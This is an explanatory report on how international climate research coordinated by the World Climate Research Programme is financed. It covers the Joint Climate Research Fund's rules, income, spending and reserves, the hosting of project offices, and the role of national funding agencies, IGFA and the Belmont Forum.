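# Coordinating Climate Research Without Funding Power: The Joint Climate Research Fund, the International Group of Funding Agencies and the Belmont Forum

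## How international climate research is paid for

The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) plans and coordinates international research on the physical climate system, that is, the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land surface, and how they interact. Since 1980 it has aimed to find out how predictable the climate is and how much people influence it. Its committees work out which experiments matter most, and its working groups persuade climate modellers in many countries to run the same simulations so that anyone can compare the results. Those simulations underpin the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. WCRP pays for almost none of this research. National governments fund it through research councils, ministries and space agencies, each of which decides for itself what to support.

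Over four decades, the backers of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) and national funders have tried several ways of directing national money to shared priorities. A small trust fund, the Joint Climate Research Fund (JCRF), pays for meetings and some staff costs. Individual countries pay for the offices that run particular projects. In 1990 several funders formed an informal club, the International Group of Funding Agencies for Global Change Research (IGFA), to compare plans. Its successor, the Belmont Forum, runs joint calls, in which several funders issue one call for proposals and judge the proposals together. None of these arrangements has given WCRP its own research budget.

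### The programme and its sponsors

Three sponsors jointly own WCRP. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, and had 191 member states and territories in 2018. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC) is the marine science body within UNESCO. The International Science Council (ISC) is non-governmental. *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)* (Slingo, New and colleagues, 2018) describes its members as 40 international scientific unions and more than 140 national and regional bodies, including academies and research councils. The ISC was formed in 2018, when the International Council for Science (ICSU) merged with its social science counterpart, so earlier documents refer to ICSU.

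WMO and ICSU founded WCRP to succeed a joint programme on the atmosphere that they had begun in 1967. According to IOC (2005), its member states had recognised by the early 1990s that climate research would not progress unless oceanographers and meteorologists worked together more closely at every level. In 1991 IOC's assembly decided that IOC would join as a full partner. Its entry brought a yearly payment into the trust fund and gave oceanographers six of the 18 seats on the Joint Scientific Committee, the body of scientists that sets WCRP's priorities.

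None of the three sponsors could have paid for the science that the programme needs. According to ICSU's *The International Council for Science and Climate Change* (2015), ICSU would often cover some or all of the cost of planning and starting a new programme, while the money for the research itself would come from elsewhere. ICSU offered help in persuading funders, for instance by making sure that funding agencies knew a programme's aims.

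The sponsors wrote the same division of labour into WCRP's constitution, WMO, ICSU and IOC's *Agreement Between the World Meteorological Organization, the International Council of Scientific Unions* (1993). They assumed that research establishments "within nations" carry out the work, and gave the programme the task of coordinating and enhancing those national efforts. One of its main functions is to identify research priorities "for recommendation to national scientific institutes and funding agencies". Unlike a body that commissions research, WCRP has no contract with the scientists who carry out its plans and no payments to withhold if the work goes wrong. Slingo and colleagues, whom the sponsors had asked to review the programme, concluded that WCRP is not a funding agency and so "cannot dictate" what the participating scientists do. It has to win their commitment, and keeps it only while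 they benefit from taking part.

### Where the money comes from

By far the largest flow is research money, which pays scientists to do research and is nearly all national. Stammer and Cleugh (2021), in *WCRP Income Strategy*, a draft by the chair and vice-chair of the Joint Scientific Committee, traced the funding of all WCRP science to national agencies and academies. The agencies often consult WCRP's leaders before launching a call for proposals, but they run the calls, judge the proposals and award the grants themselves. Stammer and Cleugh gave no total because the amount varies by year and region. Slingo (2019), in *Review of the World Climate Research Programme*, wrote that the IPCC's sixth report would draw on more than US$4 billion of nationally funded research. She gave no breakdown, and any such figure depends on what is counted, such as whether it includes a weather satellite whose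 data climate scientists also use, so hers is useful only as an order of magnitude.

Everything else is coordination money, which pays for the meetings, planning, staff and offices that link research funded by others. Funders also call it glue money. It reaches WCRP by two routes.

Each of WCRP's core projects has an office that handles its daily business, and an institution in the host country usually pays for that office. NASA's money, for example, goes directly to the office of the project on the global energy and water cycle. When Stammer and Cleugh wrote, the German Aerospace Center was funding the office of the project on the stratosphere, and the European Space Agency had just agreed to fund a new office for the model comparisons, at about 900,000 Swiss francs a year. They value all the project offices in 2020 at 2.8 million francs in their table but 3.6 million in their text, and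 do not explain the difference. Even on the lower figure, the offices made up 59% of the income that they attributed to WCRP for 2020 and 2021 together, so most of the programme's support came from a few institutions, each paying for one part of it.

The other route is the JCRF, which WMO holds on behalf of the sponsors. It pays for expert meetings, conferences, the yearly session of the Joint Scientific Committee and part of the cost of a small secretariat in Geneva. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of the research they support. In 2019, the main items that Stammer and Cleugh list came to about 0.6 million francs, excluding WMO's staff, consultants and charges. The sponsors pay into the fund, and some countries make voluntary contributions, which they can stop at any time. WCRP names eleven such countries, and the money typically comes from an academy or a research council. Germany's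 contribution comes from the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, which also awards research grants to German scientists.

The money in all three flows comes mostly from national treasuries, but a good deal of support is given in kind, as staff time, office space or services. The home institutions of the committee's chair and vice-chair pay for the time each gives to WCRP, which is at least a day a week. Institutes in Paris and Bergen lend staff to the secretariat. Stammer and Cleugh estimate that about 5,500 scientists take part in coordination work as volunteers, which in practice means that their employers pay for it.

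The three flows of money differ mainly in who decides how to spend them. National agencies decide on research money grant by grant. Host institutions decide whether to fund a project office, usually for one project and for as long as they remain interested. The JCRF, the smallest of the three, is the only one whose spending follows the recommendations of the programme's own scientific committee, within limits that the sponsors set.

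### Why agencies rarely pay researchers abroad

Funding agencies could put some of their grant money into one international pot and let WCRP's scientists, or a similar panel, choose the best projects in any country. They have considered weaker versions of this idea and decided against them. In October 1999 representatives of 18 IGFA countries met in Beijing. According to IGFA's *Meeting Report No. 11* (2000), one session chair began with the mismatch between global research and national funding. The session concluded that the possibilities for moving funds across borders were "very limited" and that any substantial change would take political will. The meeting also considered a global fund for glue money, which pays for meetings and secretariats, and judged it unrealistic. These costs are small compared with research grants, so agencies that would not pool them were unlikely to pool their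 grants.

National agencies have several likely reasons to be reluctant to fund research abroad. An agency's mandate is usually to build up science in its own country by training students, keeping laboratories working and serving needs that the government has named. A grant to a foreign laboratory may produce excellent science and still do little of that. Parliament votes the agency's budget, often a year at a time, and its members have universities in their own constituencies. They can easily ask why money went to another country, and the agency may find it awkward to answer. Auditing is perhaps the most stubborn obstacle, because an agency must show where its money went. It knows the accounting rules at universities in its own country and can send someone to check the books. At a university abroad, the rules on salaries, overheads and equipment may all differ, and the agency may have no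 practical way to recover money that is misspent.

These pressures are strong, but they have exceptions. Legislators sometimes want international work. In the Global Change Research Act of 1990, for example, the US Congress required international cooperation in research. But an agency can meet such a requirement by paying its own scientists to work with foreign ones, without paying the foreign scientists.

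Political pressure can also push an agency toward purely national programmes. Roederer (2022), in *First shots of the climate revolution*, recalls that in the early 1980s politicians were pressing NASA to do something more directly relevant to voters than landing astronauts on the Moon. NASA responded with a programme on the habitability of the Earth that, in his judgement, overlooked the need for international cooperation. Roederer helped to lead a rival international plan, so his account is partisan, but the incentive he describes is common.

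Even when each agency pays only for its own side of a joint project, differences between the agencies' rules get in the way. Subra Suresh, as head of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), argued in 2011 that differing standards for funding and conducting science were among the "most fundamental barriers" to international collaboration, according to *World's science funders announce Global Research Council* (2012). His colleague David Stonner said in Physics Today's *New international scientific organization is launched* that agencies place varying requirements on grant recipients. The new Global Research Council's first product was a set of six common principles for reviewing proposals, including transparency and impartiality. Funders still needed to agree on these principles in 2012, which suggests that their procedures differed considerably.

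### Why they want a common plan anyway

Much of the climate science a national agency could fund at home is worth little without research from other countries, which gives the agency a reason not to ignore the international programme. To learn how the ocean carries heat around the planet, for example, a country needs measurements from waters far from its own coast, where it has no ships. The cheapest way to get them is to agree with other countries on who goes where.

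The forerunner of WCRP had already shown how countries could coordinate research without pooling grant money. In the summer of 1974 the Atlantic Tropical Experiment put 40 research ships, 12 research aircraft and a large number of buoys into the tropical Atlantic between Africa and South America, with 20 countries contributing. The countries kept their own ships and budgets and lent staff to a project office in Senegal, which directed the operations. Each day the organisers drew up a plan to suit the weather, and the ships and aircraft followed it. Afterwards the participating countries divided up the data processing and made the results available to scientists everywhere without restriction. According to ICSU, the experiment yielded more than a thousand scientific papers.

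Cost is another reason to coordinate internationally. Stammer and Cleugh describe WCRP's questions as too large and too complex for a single nation or agency, which is clearly true of a global observing network. Coordination also helps agencies avoid duplication. Two agencies that don't share their plans may each pay for a survey of the same stretch of sea and leave the next one unsurveyed. With climate models, however, agencies want a particular kind of duplication. A simulation from one model is much more informative if twenty other groups have run the same experiment, because the spread between the models gives a rough idea of how far to trust any of them. Somebody has to specify the experiment, and no single national agency has the standing to do it for the others.

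The financial value of this coordination is harder to estimate. Slingo, who had chaired the sponsors' own review, calls the return "massive gearing", by which she means that a little money spent on WCRP steers a great deal of national funding. The claim is difficult to test because many of those national projects would surely have gone ahead in some form without an international plan. It is strongest for work such as the model comparisons, which could hardly exist without coordination.

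Open data make a common plan attractive, but they also weaken each country's reason to pay for the plan, because a country that contributes nothing still gets the data. This problem especially affects funding for coordination. A country that buys a ship or a supercomputer at least has something to keep, whereas each country's share of the benefits from a planning meeting in Geneva is too small for its finance ministry to notice losing it.

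WCRP sets priorities for international climate research and can identify which measurements are missing, but it cannot pay anyone to make them. Funding agencies can, but they answer to governments and must justify each award at home, under their own rules, to people who may never have heard of WCRP. Both sides gain if the awards together meet the international priorities, but neither can make that happen alone.

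### Dates

- **1980:** WMO and ICSU's agreement on WCRP takes effect on 1 January. A World Climate Conference in Geneva had called for a climate programme the year before.
- **1990:** Agencies that fund research on global environmental change form IGFA.
- **1993:** IOC becomes the third sponsor of WCRP on 1 January, under a new agreement.
- **2009:** The Belmont Forum begins. It grew out of a small conference of senior funding officials that, according to Fundit's *Belmont Forum*, NSF and the UK's Natural Environment Research Council hosted in the United States that June.
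- **2014:** IGFA and the Belmont Forum merge. Belmont Forum's *History* has IGFA turning into the Forum in 2009, but IGFA was still meeting in its own name in October 2014, when, as Belmont Forum's *IGFA-Beijing IGFA Meeting Summary* (2017) records, members were debating what the merged body should do.

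## How the Joint Climate Research Fund works

The JCRF is an account that WMO keeps for the three sponsors. It has no premises or board of its own, and about two pages of rules set out who may pay in, who decides how to use the money and who signs for it.

### Who controls the account

The fund's rules are in an annex to the 1993 agreement between WMO, ICSU and IOC. WMO's Secretary-General administers the fund and authorises every payment. WMO's financial regulations apply, including those on external audit, and WMO must send the other two sponsors a statement of income and spending by 1 April after each two-year budget period. Stammer and Cleugh report that independent auditors now examine the fund every year.

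The Secretary-General can make payments from the fund only in line with the recommendations of the Joint Scientific Committee and any relevant decision by the sponsors' executive bodies. The director of WCRP answers to the committee's chair on scientific matters and to the Secretary-General on financial ones.

Under the agreement, the committee draws up two-year budget estimates and submits them to the executive bodies of all three sponsors. If those bodies approve different amounts, the lowest prevails. This protects each sponsor from having to pay more than it approved, but if applied strictly, it would let any one of them shrink the whole programme by approving less. However, the agreement also allows a sponsor to pay more without matching money from the others.

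The agreement expects the sponsors normally to pay equal amounts, but their contributions were far from equal in the one two-year budget that IOC published in full, for 2004–05. WMO was to pay 3.9 million Swiss francs, ICSU 786,000 and IOC 655,000, so WMO's share was 73%. Had all three paid only what IOC paid, the fund would have had just under 2 million francs for the two years, while staff alone cost 3.3 million.

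Approval has also been less joint than the text implies. WMO's member states set its spending for four years at a time at their Congress. The 2003 Congress approved the figures for 2004–07. WMO's Executive Council met straight afterwards, approved the fund's 2004–05 budget and wrote in the sums it expected from ICSU and IOC, which then had to find the money under their own procedures. According to IOC's *Future Path of the World Climate Research Programme* (2007), ICSU traditionally gave US$300,000 a year, and WCRP was asking IOC to confirm a payment of $125,000 a year, if possible in the first quarter. Both sums were in dollars, while the fund pays many of its bills in francs. ICSU's $300,000 came to 393,000 francs at the exchange rate WMO used in 2003, but only 360,000 at the 2007 rate, so the fund lost 33,000 francs a year through the change in exchange rate alone.

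Any sponsor can end the agreement with two years' notice. WMO would then settle the fund's commitments, and the three sponsors would divide the remaining balance in proportion to what each had paid in. Countries that make voluntary contributions would have no claim on the balance under the agreement. They also have no formal say over spending, because the three sponsors jointly choose the scientific committee that decides how the money is used.

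### What goes in

WMO's contribution is the largest and the hardest to interpret, because it has two parts. Most of it pays for the secretariat in Geneva, which had four posts in 2021 and cost about 1.2 million francs a year, including running costs and staff travel. Those four people also work on WMO's own business, such as preparing for its Congress, so not all of this money goes to coordinating WCRP. The other part is cash for WCRP's activities, and only this part appears in the budgets that the scientific committee now sees. The 2004–05 budget included the salaries. The drop from its 5.4 million francs to the few hundred thousand of recent years is therefore partly due to a change in what the budget covers, although the sponsors' payments also fell a lot.

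Some of WMO's cash is earmarked. In 2021 the total was 449,000 francs, of which 366,000 was the basic payment and the rest was for a prize, some fellowships and WCRP's training arm, the Academy.

IOC pays about 23,000 francs a year. The ISC has made no regular cash payments for many years and counts its support as indirect, through the national academies that are its members. WCRP writes to these academies every year to ask for money. *Budget and Finance*, a set of WCRP slides from December 2020, notes that the letters had also gone to countries that had not paid before. The letters bring in modest sums. WCRP (2021) lists eight countries that paid a total of 198,000 francs in 2020. Nine countries paid 152,000 in 2021, an average of less than 17,000 each.

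The remaining source is grants, which require a proposal, whereas voluntary contributions follow from a letter. In 2022 WCRP expected 30,000 francs from the UK's Royal Society and 222,000 from the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal research on global change. The American grant, which WCRP has since lost, was larger than the payments it expected from all other countries combined.

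Under the 1993 agreement, WMO's Secretary-General may accept money from outside the three sponsors if its purposes fit their aims and interests. For decades nearly all the outside money came from governments and academies, so this condition was probably not much of an obstacle. It has become one now that WCRP is approaching companies and foundations. According to WCRP (2026), a group that has found a possible donor first checks with the secretariat, then goes through WMO's due diligence, which assesses the risk to WMO's reputation. The group may not engage with the donor until WMO has cleared it. Many members of the scientific committee found this too onerous, and the committee asked the secretariat to find out whether WMO could simplify it. The checks protect WMO, but they are a heavy burden for a programme that raises money in small sums.

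### What came out in 2019 and 2022

Stammer and Cleugh list the fund's main spending items for 2019, and WCRP's *Budget and Expenditure* (2022) gives the allocations for 2022 and what each group had spent by 20 June of that year. The table compares these figures in thousands of Swiss francs.

| Item | Spent in 2019 | Budget for 2022 | Spent by 20 June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core projects (four in 2019, six in 2022) | 204 | 672.5 | 274 |
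| Modelling, data and observations | 148 | within core projects | – |
| Grand Challenges | 39 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Lighthouse Activities | – | 192 | 60.6 |
| Joint Scientific Committee | 84 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Office operation | 52 | 120 | 94 |
| 40th anniversary (2019); open science conference (2022) | 79 | 415 | 21.8 |
| Temporary staff | left out | 20 | 3.6 |
| Implementation of the new strategy | – | 50 | 5.5 |
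| Other | 7 | 70 | 0 |
| **Total** | **613** | **1,604.5** | **514.4** |

The Grand Challenges were time-limited research themes that WCRP was winding up by 2022, and the Lighthouse Activities are the five themes it started in their place. Modelling lost its separate line because WCRP had by then created two more core projects, one for modelling and observations and one for regional climate information.

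In 2019 about a third of the money went to the four core projects, an average of 51,000 francs each. Each project is an international network covering a large part of climate science, such as the role of the oceans in climate variability, or ice and snow. The scientific committee and the anniversary each cost more than the average core project received.

The 613,000 francs are the part of the year's spending that WCRP's scientists could influence, and they exclude staff. Stammer and Cleugh's income table gives WMO's total contribution in 2019 as 1,208,500 francs. Salaries came to 1,257,994 francs and other charges to 57,694, so what they call WMO's "net science contribution" was minus 107,188 francs. It had been minus 93,700 in 2017 and plus 540,000 in 2015. They do not comment on the negative figures, but the other columns make it fairly clear that savings from earlier years paid for most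 of the workshops and meetings in 2019. National contributions and IOC's payment added about 252,000 francs, which brought the fund's income to about 1.46 million, while salaries, charges and the activities in the table above came to about 1.93 million. The fund's net assets fell by 489,000 francs that year, close to the shortfall of some 470,000.

This calculation uses figures from a draft paper. In its income table, the numbers for 2015 to 2019 come from external audits and those for 2020 are estimates, but the bottom row combines all six years, giving shares of 79% for WMO, 19% for national contributions and 3% for IOC. The national figure for 2020, about 1 million francs, also includes salaries that institutes in several countries pay to people working for WCRP. Most of these salaries never passed through the fund, and the figures for earlier years exclude them. In the five audited years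 alone, WMO's share is 84% and the national share 12%. A second table lists support from the ISC and IOC in 2019 as 419,507 francs, while the first lists 252,005, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The calculation above uses the first table because its lines add up and match the fall in the fund's assets.

The 2022 budget was unusually large because of the pandemic. It was more than twice the year's expected income of 730,000 francs, of which 325,000 was to come from WMO, 23,000 from IOC and 382,000 from countries and grants. Hardly anyone could travel in 2021, so WCRP's groups spent only 190,000 francs, or 17% of what they had been given, and the fund began 2022 with 1,488,000 francs in hand. The committee used this money to give the core projects between 85,000 and 135,000 francs each, and set aside 415,000 for a large conference in 2023 that needed money in advance.

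Spending was uneven during the year. By 20 June the project on the energy and water cycle had spent all of its 85,000 francs, while the project on the stratosphere had spent none of its 105,000. A single workshop can use most of a project's allocation, so mid-year spending depends mostly on whether the workshop has taken place yet.

### The bill from WMO

The sponsors agreed in 1993 that WMO would normally cover indirect support and administrative services from its regular budget. However, Stammer and Cleugh report that some costs of the Geneva office fall directly on the fund, including building and IT charges, education grants for staff and redundancy payments, and that WCRP has to budget for them every year. They trace this to the terms of the original agreement. The wording leaves room for this, since "normally" allows exceptions and a different annex makes the fund pay for the planning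 staff, except those seconded from other organisations.

These charges are awkward mainly because they vary so much from year to year. They came to 184,000 francs in 2015, 74,000 in 2017 and 58,000 in 2019, and Stammer and Cleugh estimated 194,000 for 2020, almost exactly what all the contributing countries together paid into the fund that year. An academy that gave money for climate workshops might not expect an equal sum to go on office costs and staff entitlements. On the other hand, hosting the fund at WMO gives WCRP a great deal, including an employer for its staff, an auditor and a standing in international law that a loose network of scientists could not easily acquire.

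### What such sums can buy

A core project's 85,000 francs for 2022 was about what the scientific committee alone cost in 2019. It would have paid for one post in Geneva for three or four months, including overheads. If a trip to a meeting costs 2,500 francs, which is a plausible guess, it would have paid for 34 trips, or two small workshops.

Historically, most of the countries' money was spent on bringing together scientists who already had salaries, laboratories and grants at home, so that they could agree on an experiment, divide up the work or write a joint assessment. The 2026 budget, for example, includes 20,000 francs for the first meeting of the people planning a Global Precipitation Experiment. If that experiment happens, national agencies will pay far more for the instruments and for the people who analyse the rainfall data. IOC put global spending on climate research in 2007 at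 around $10 billion, of which less than 0.1% went on international coordination. These figures are very round and come from a request for more money, but a ratio of this kind is plausible.

The fund is too small to pay for research, with minor exceptions. WCRP offers fellowships, some for projects of one to four months, to help start work in the least developed countries and small island states, and the committee can support a short research activity if it leads to a definite product. But the fund's 2022 income, divided among six core projects and five Lighthouse Activities, would have come to about 66,000 francs each, too little to run a field campaign or employ a small research team for a year.

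If the committee thinks a project has lost direction, it can cut the allocation, but the project will just hold fewer meetings. The money does let the committee decide which discussions take place in person, which is still useful for a planning body.

### How the committee divides the money

Since the 2025 budget, WCRP has followed a procedure it published in March 2024 (WCRP, 2024). Each spring, the core projects, the Lighthouse Activities and the Academy fill in a template with their requests for the following year. A budget task force from the scientific committee compares the requests with expected income and drafts a budget. The full committee decides on the budget at its annual session and also identifies topics for which WCRP will have to look for extra money.

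The procedure divides spending into five categories. Baseline funding covers a group's regular work, mostly its essential meetings, at least half of which must be online. The committee reviews the amount only every two or three years and lets the group's own steering committee decide how to use it, though what the group receives each year still depends on the fund's income. Strategic money is for one-off efforts, such as a conference or an assessment paper, and groups compete for it every year. The other categories are training, shared services such as communications, and administrative help for the Lighthouse Activities and the Academy until they find outside support. The categories exclude the costs of running the project offices, because each office has its own agreement with WMO.

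Under the 1993 text, the sponsors' executive bodies were supposed to vote on the committee's estimates. The 2024 procedure gives these bodies no role, and the committee's decision is final. The sponsors still control the size of their own payments, which is arguably the control that matters most to them.

One weakness is that the committee is also an applicant. For 2026 it asked for 110,000 francs for its own cross-cutting work, about as much as the average core project. At the committee's session in April 2026, someone remarked that the committee's budget looked disproportionately high next to those of the core projects. The chair, Tim Naish, acknowledged the concern, and in closed session the committee raised the allocations for core activities in 2027. The committee made this correction only because the people affected could see the figures and object.

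In the 2026 round, groups asked for 1,240,500 francs, and the finance committee had 470,000 to give out, or 38% of the total requested. The committee started with a flat 40,000 for each core project and 15,000 for each Lighthouse Activity, rather than trying to rank every proposal. It then adjusted these amounts for a few priorities, such as a general assembly that one project holds every few years, and let the groups decide what to drop.

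### Why the fund keeps a reserve

The 1993 agreement lets the fund keep unspent money from one budget period to the next, whereas many government programmes would have to return it. WCRP could hardly operate without this rule, because it has to commit money before it knows how much it will receive.

Contributions from countries in 2021 arrived late and fell well short of forecasts. In December 2020 the secretariat expected 354,000 francs from countries for 2021, not counting any American grant. By the middle of 2021 it had received 27,000 and expected a total of 260,000, but the final figure was 152,000. In 2022 it expected 130,000 from countries other than the US and UK, had received 55,000 by 20 June and planned to send reminders in September or October. By then, projects have already booked venues for their autumn workshops and participants have bought their tickets. Without savings, the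 secretariat could approve each meeting only once the money for it had arrived, and few international meetings can be organised at such short notice.

A balance like this also covers unexpected costs, such as redundancy payments. But part of it can be unplanned, as when the fund grew from 559,000 francs at the end of 2019 to 880,000 at the end of 2020 and 1,488,000 at the end of 2021. Some of the last figure was probably not free to spend, since the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA, had given more than 200,000 francs for the 2023 conference. A large balance is awkward for a body that writes to academies every year to ask for help. In the December 2020 slides, WCRP suggested that groups should not carry all their unspent money into 2021. They would instead get somewhat larger new allocations and could ask for more case by case, so the savings would stay in the common pot, where the committee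 could move them.

The draft budget for 2023 assumed that groups would use their full allocations in both 2022 and 2023. That would have left 70,500 francs for 2024, not counting some 200,000 that donors had promised for the conference. If the groups had spent that much, a single late payment could have stopped the meetings.

The range of possible income for 2026 was even wider. WCRP's *Financial Landscape And Opportunities* (2025) gives a best case of 950,000 francs and a worst case of 381,000, with most of the gap depending on the American grant. The secretariat did not expect an answer until September or October 2025, so the finance committee planned for the worst case and took 163,000 francs from the reserve to cover part of the shortfall. Separately, the scientific committee set up a contingency fund of 100,000 francs for communications, essential travel and fundraising. It also reduced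 its own expenses by holding its 2026 session entirely online.

Even the size of the reserve was uncertain. In 2025 the secretariat could not give an accurate figure for the year's spending so far, because the fund's accounts are in WMO's finance system, which WMO was changing. In April 2026 Mike Sparrow, who heads the secretariat, warned the committee that the reserve could not support the 2027 budget to the same extent. Between the open and closed sessions, the reserve turned out to be about 260,000 francs larger than his cautious estimate. The difference was more than the entire basic payment from WMO assumed in the worst case for 2026. The revised 2027 budget took account of the larger reserve and some new money from New Zealand.

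## How national agencies' money came to support the programme's priorities

The Joint Climate Research Fund pays for scientists to meet, and their meetings usually produce a document, such as a list of missing measurements or the design for a set of simulations. Only national agencies have the money to act on these documents, and WCRP cannot instruct them to do so. Several groups therefore have to take up a priority before any scientist receives a grant to work on it.

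### From a science plan to a grant

The process starts when scientists agree on what is missing. Each core project has a steering committee that plans its work, and WCRP also takes part in larger workshops. In October 2007, for example, scientists met in Sydney to identify gaps exposed by the IPCC's latest report. These included how the climate would change over the next 30 years or so, what causes changes from one decade to the next, and projections detailed enough for regional planning. The *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)* (Baker and colleagues, 2009), written by a panel that WCRP's sponsors and IGFA had appointed, describes the workshop.

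Someone in each country then has to take up the international plan. Traditionally this was a national committee of scientists, often under the country's academy. The committee can tell the government which parts of the plan the country is well placed to carry out, and pass the country's views back to WCRP. In 2008 Denmark had a committee for WCRP itself, while the Netherlands, India and Australia each had one for global environmental change. Agency staff can also hear about the plans directly. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used to send people to many of the Joint Scientific Committee's meetings to keep up with developments.

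If an agency likes the idea, it can launch a national call for proposals. The staff who write the call may borrow from the plan, but they will probably leave out anything that their own scientists cannot do or that their ministry does not want. Stammer and Cleugh write that agencies often consult WCRP's leaders at this stage, but they do not give an example. An agency can also support a priority without a special call. Many agencies run open competitions in which scientists propose their own topics, and an applicant can cite the WCRP plan as evidence that the question matters.

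Finally, the proposal goes through ordinary peer review. Reviewers judge the quality of the science, whether the team can do the work and whether the cost is reasonable. WCRP has no vote, and a proposal that fits its plan perfectly can lose to a better one on another subject. WCRP's influence at this stage is mostly indirect. Climate research is a fairly small field, so some reviewers have probably attended WCRP's meetings or helped write the plan.

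The IPCC's next report on the physical science was due in early 2013 and could use only published papers. Baker and colleagues worked back from that date and concluded that the relevant research should already be under way or in proposals for funding in 2009. That left agencies little more than a year after the Sydney workshop to read its report, write a call and judge the proposals. The panel also knew of no major coordinated effort by WCRP to decide which gaps to tackle first, so an agency that wanted to help had a long list of topics and little guidance on choosing among them.

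For the climate model comparisons, a WCRP working group specifies the simulations, and the large modelling centres run them with their own staff and supercomputers. The centres' directors can often commit to this without waiting for a call for proposals, because their governments already pay for the machines. Separate grants may later pay university scientists to analyse the results.

### Project offices

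A project office is stronger evidence of support for WCRP than a research grant, because its host pays specifically to run part of the programme. A grant shows that an agency liked a proposal, which may have had nothing to do with WCRP. The host's money covers staff salaries and travel, as well as running costs such as printing and computing.

The offices' total for 2020 was probably 2.8 million francs, the figure in Stammer and Cleugh's table. The 3.6 million given for 2020 in their text is probably the 2021 figure, because it is close to the table's estimate of 3,680,460 for that year, when the new office for the model comparisons was due to open. Their paper also names the host or host country of most of the offices.

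| What the office coordinates | Who paid for it or where it was in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Global energy and water cycle | NASA |
| Stratosphere | German Aerospace Center |
| Climate model comparisons | European Space Agency (new) |
| Oceans and climate variability | First Institute of Oceanography in Qingdao and Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology in Pune; several US agencies for a separate US office |
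| Ice and snow | University of Bergen, with a possible second office in Massachusetts |
| Regional climate projections | Sweden |
| Forecasts from weeks to seasons ahead | South Korea |

The second office for ice and snow depended on a proposal for NSF and NASA funding that its backers were still revising. Scientists may therefore have to write a proposal and wait for an agency's decision even to fund an office.

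Hosts appear to gain more users for what they already produce. Slingo and colleagues thought that national agencies had taken an interest in WCRP partly because it brought national products to the rest of the world and increased the return on their spending at home. This fits the space agencies well. NASA operates satellites that observe clouds and rainfall, and the energy and water project has produced global datasets that scientists around the world use. The European Space Agency can expect more people to use its measurements if modellers routinely check their simulations against them. An office costs 900,000 francs a year, far less than a satellite, which can cost hundreds of millions.

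A host also has the staff nearby and gives its scientists easy contact with colleagues abroad, which is probably valuable to an institute that wants a higher profile. Baker and colleagues noted that several countries had recently offered to host secretariat functions for the IPCC, and concluded that countries will pay for coordination if they expect a return on it.

However, a host chooses the part of WCRP that suits it. According to Slingo and colleagues, a funder such as NSF could easily see the value of an activity that would produce a dataset, and they cited NASA's long support of the energy and water project as an example. They found it much less obvious how the same funder could support a Grand Challenge, whose theme cut across several projects. WCRP's leaders had therefore put some of their top priorities in a form that agencies found hard to fund.

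Offices also make the programme harder to manage from the centre. The group that produces regional climate projections was formally part of a WCRP working group on regional climate, but once it had its own office it worked independently, and the working group struggled to find a role. When Slingo and colleagues recommended replacing the core projects with a new structure, they accepted that the contracts for the offices would slow the change and suggested 2022 as the latest date for completing it. A host's commitment gives a project some stability, but it also makes it harder for the scientific committee to close the project or merge it with another.

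Project offices organise panels and meetings and keep scattered scientists in touch. They do not award research grants. An agency that pays for a project office has clearly decided the project is useful, but its grants may still go to the same work as before.

### Volunteer labour

Most of the people who carry WCRP's priorities back to national agencies are volunteers. Stammer and Cleugh give a figure of about 5,500 and list 17 members of the scientific committee, 1,200 people in the programme's core activities, 4,200 who took part in workshops and conferences, and 1,200 who joined a round of regional consultations. These add up to 6,617, or 5,417 without the consultations, so their total probably leaves the consultations out.

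The paper describes all these people as continuously involved, but it counts someone who spent three days at a conference the same as someone who ran a working group all year. It does not explain whether a person who did both was counted twice. A looser definition would give a much larger number. Slingo and colleagues report that about 3,000 scientists took part in the stratosphere project's activities alone, and that the other three core projects had similar numbers.

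The time of the 1,217 people on the committee and in the core activities is probably the most valuable part. If each of them gave ten working days a year, together they would contribute about 55 years of full-time work. At 150,000 francs a year for salary and overheads, that would be worth about 8 million francs, roughly three times the cost of the project offices in 2020. The ten days and the 150,000 francs are both guesses, but even if one of them were double the true figure, the volunteers' time would still be worth more than the offices cost.

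Universities and research institutes pay for nearly all of the time scientists give to WCRP, often without making any decision about the programme. They expect the scientists they employ to do some service to the field, and some choose to serve on a WCRP panel. This support is hard to cut because no budget has a line for it, but WCRP cannot direct it. Slingo and colleagues point out that thousands of scientists go along with WCRP's objectives partly because they helped to set them.

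### What the 2009 review found

WCRP's sponsors and IGFA appointed a panel to review the programme under D. James Baker, a former head of the US ocean and atmosphere agency. The panel met three times in 2008. Its main question was what scientists, sponsors and users gained from the programme "that they would not have gained if the international programme did not exist". The sponsors also asked whether WCRP had influenced national programmes, for example by providing a framework in which countries could set their goals and priorities.

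Baker and colleagues concluded that WCRP was most valuable for bringing together scientists from different countries and helping them set joint objectives. The people they surveyed thought its impact had been strongest internationally, as with the World Ocean Circulation Experiment, a global survey of the oceans, and regionally, as with a large study of the West African monsoon. They saw less impact at the national level, where agencies award the grants.

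The survey is weak evidence, though. It had only 23 responses, and the panel used it only to identify general trends. Six of the listed respondents were national committees of a sister programme on the chemistry and biology of the Earth, two came from the International Mathematical Union, and one was a former president of the International Union of Food Science and Technology. Very few worked for a national agency that awarded climate grants. The panel also interviewed senior climate scientists and officials, who knew the programme much better but had mostly worked with it or for its sponsors.

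The panel found that WCRP was little known in many countries, even though it had contributed a great deal to the IPCC's reports. Baker and colleagues wrote that this had recently made it harder for some national research communities to get money for work related to WCRP's projects. They gave no figures and named no countries. If they were right, agencies in those countries were not looking to WCRP's plans when they set their priorities, and naming WCRP in a proposal did not help the applicant much.

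The panel concluded that WCRP lacked the funding, focus and planning to meet the challenges of climate change. Support for the secretariat had fallen by 30% in ten years because its budgets had stayed flat while costs rose. The sponsors had asked the panel whether spending on planning and coordination should rise from about 0.5% of the total research budget to 1%, as an earlier ICSU assessment had recommended. Baker and colleagues did not endorse a percentage, but proposed that IGFA work out the right level and help find the money, and that WCRP also approach foundations.

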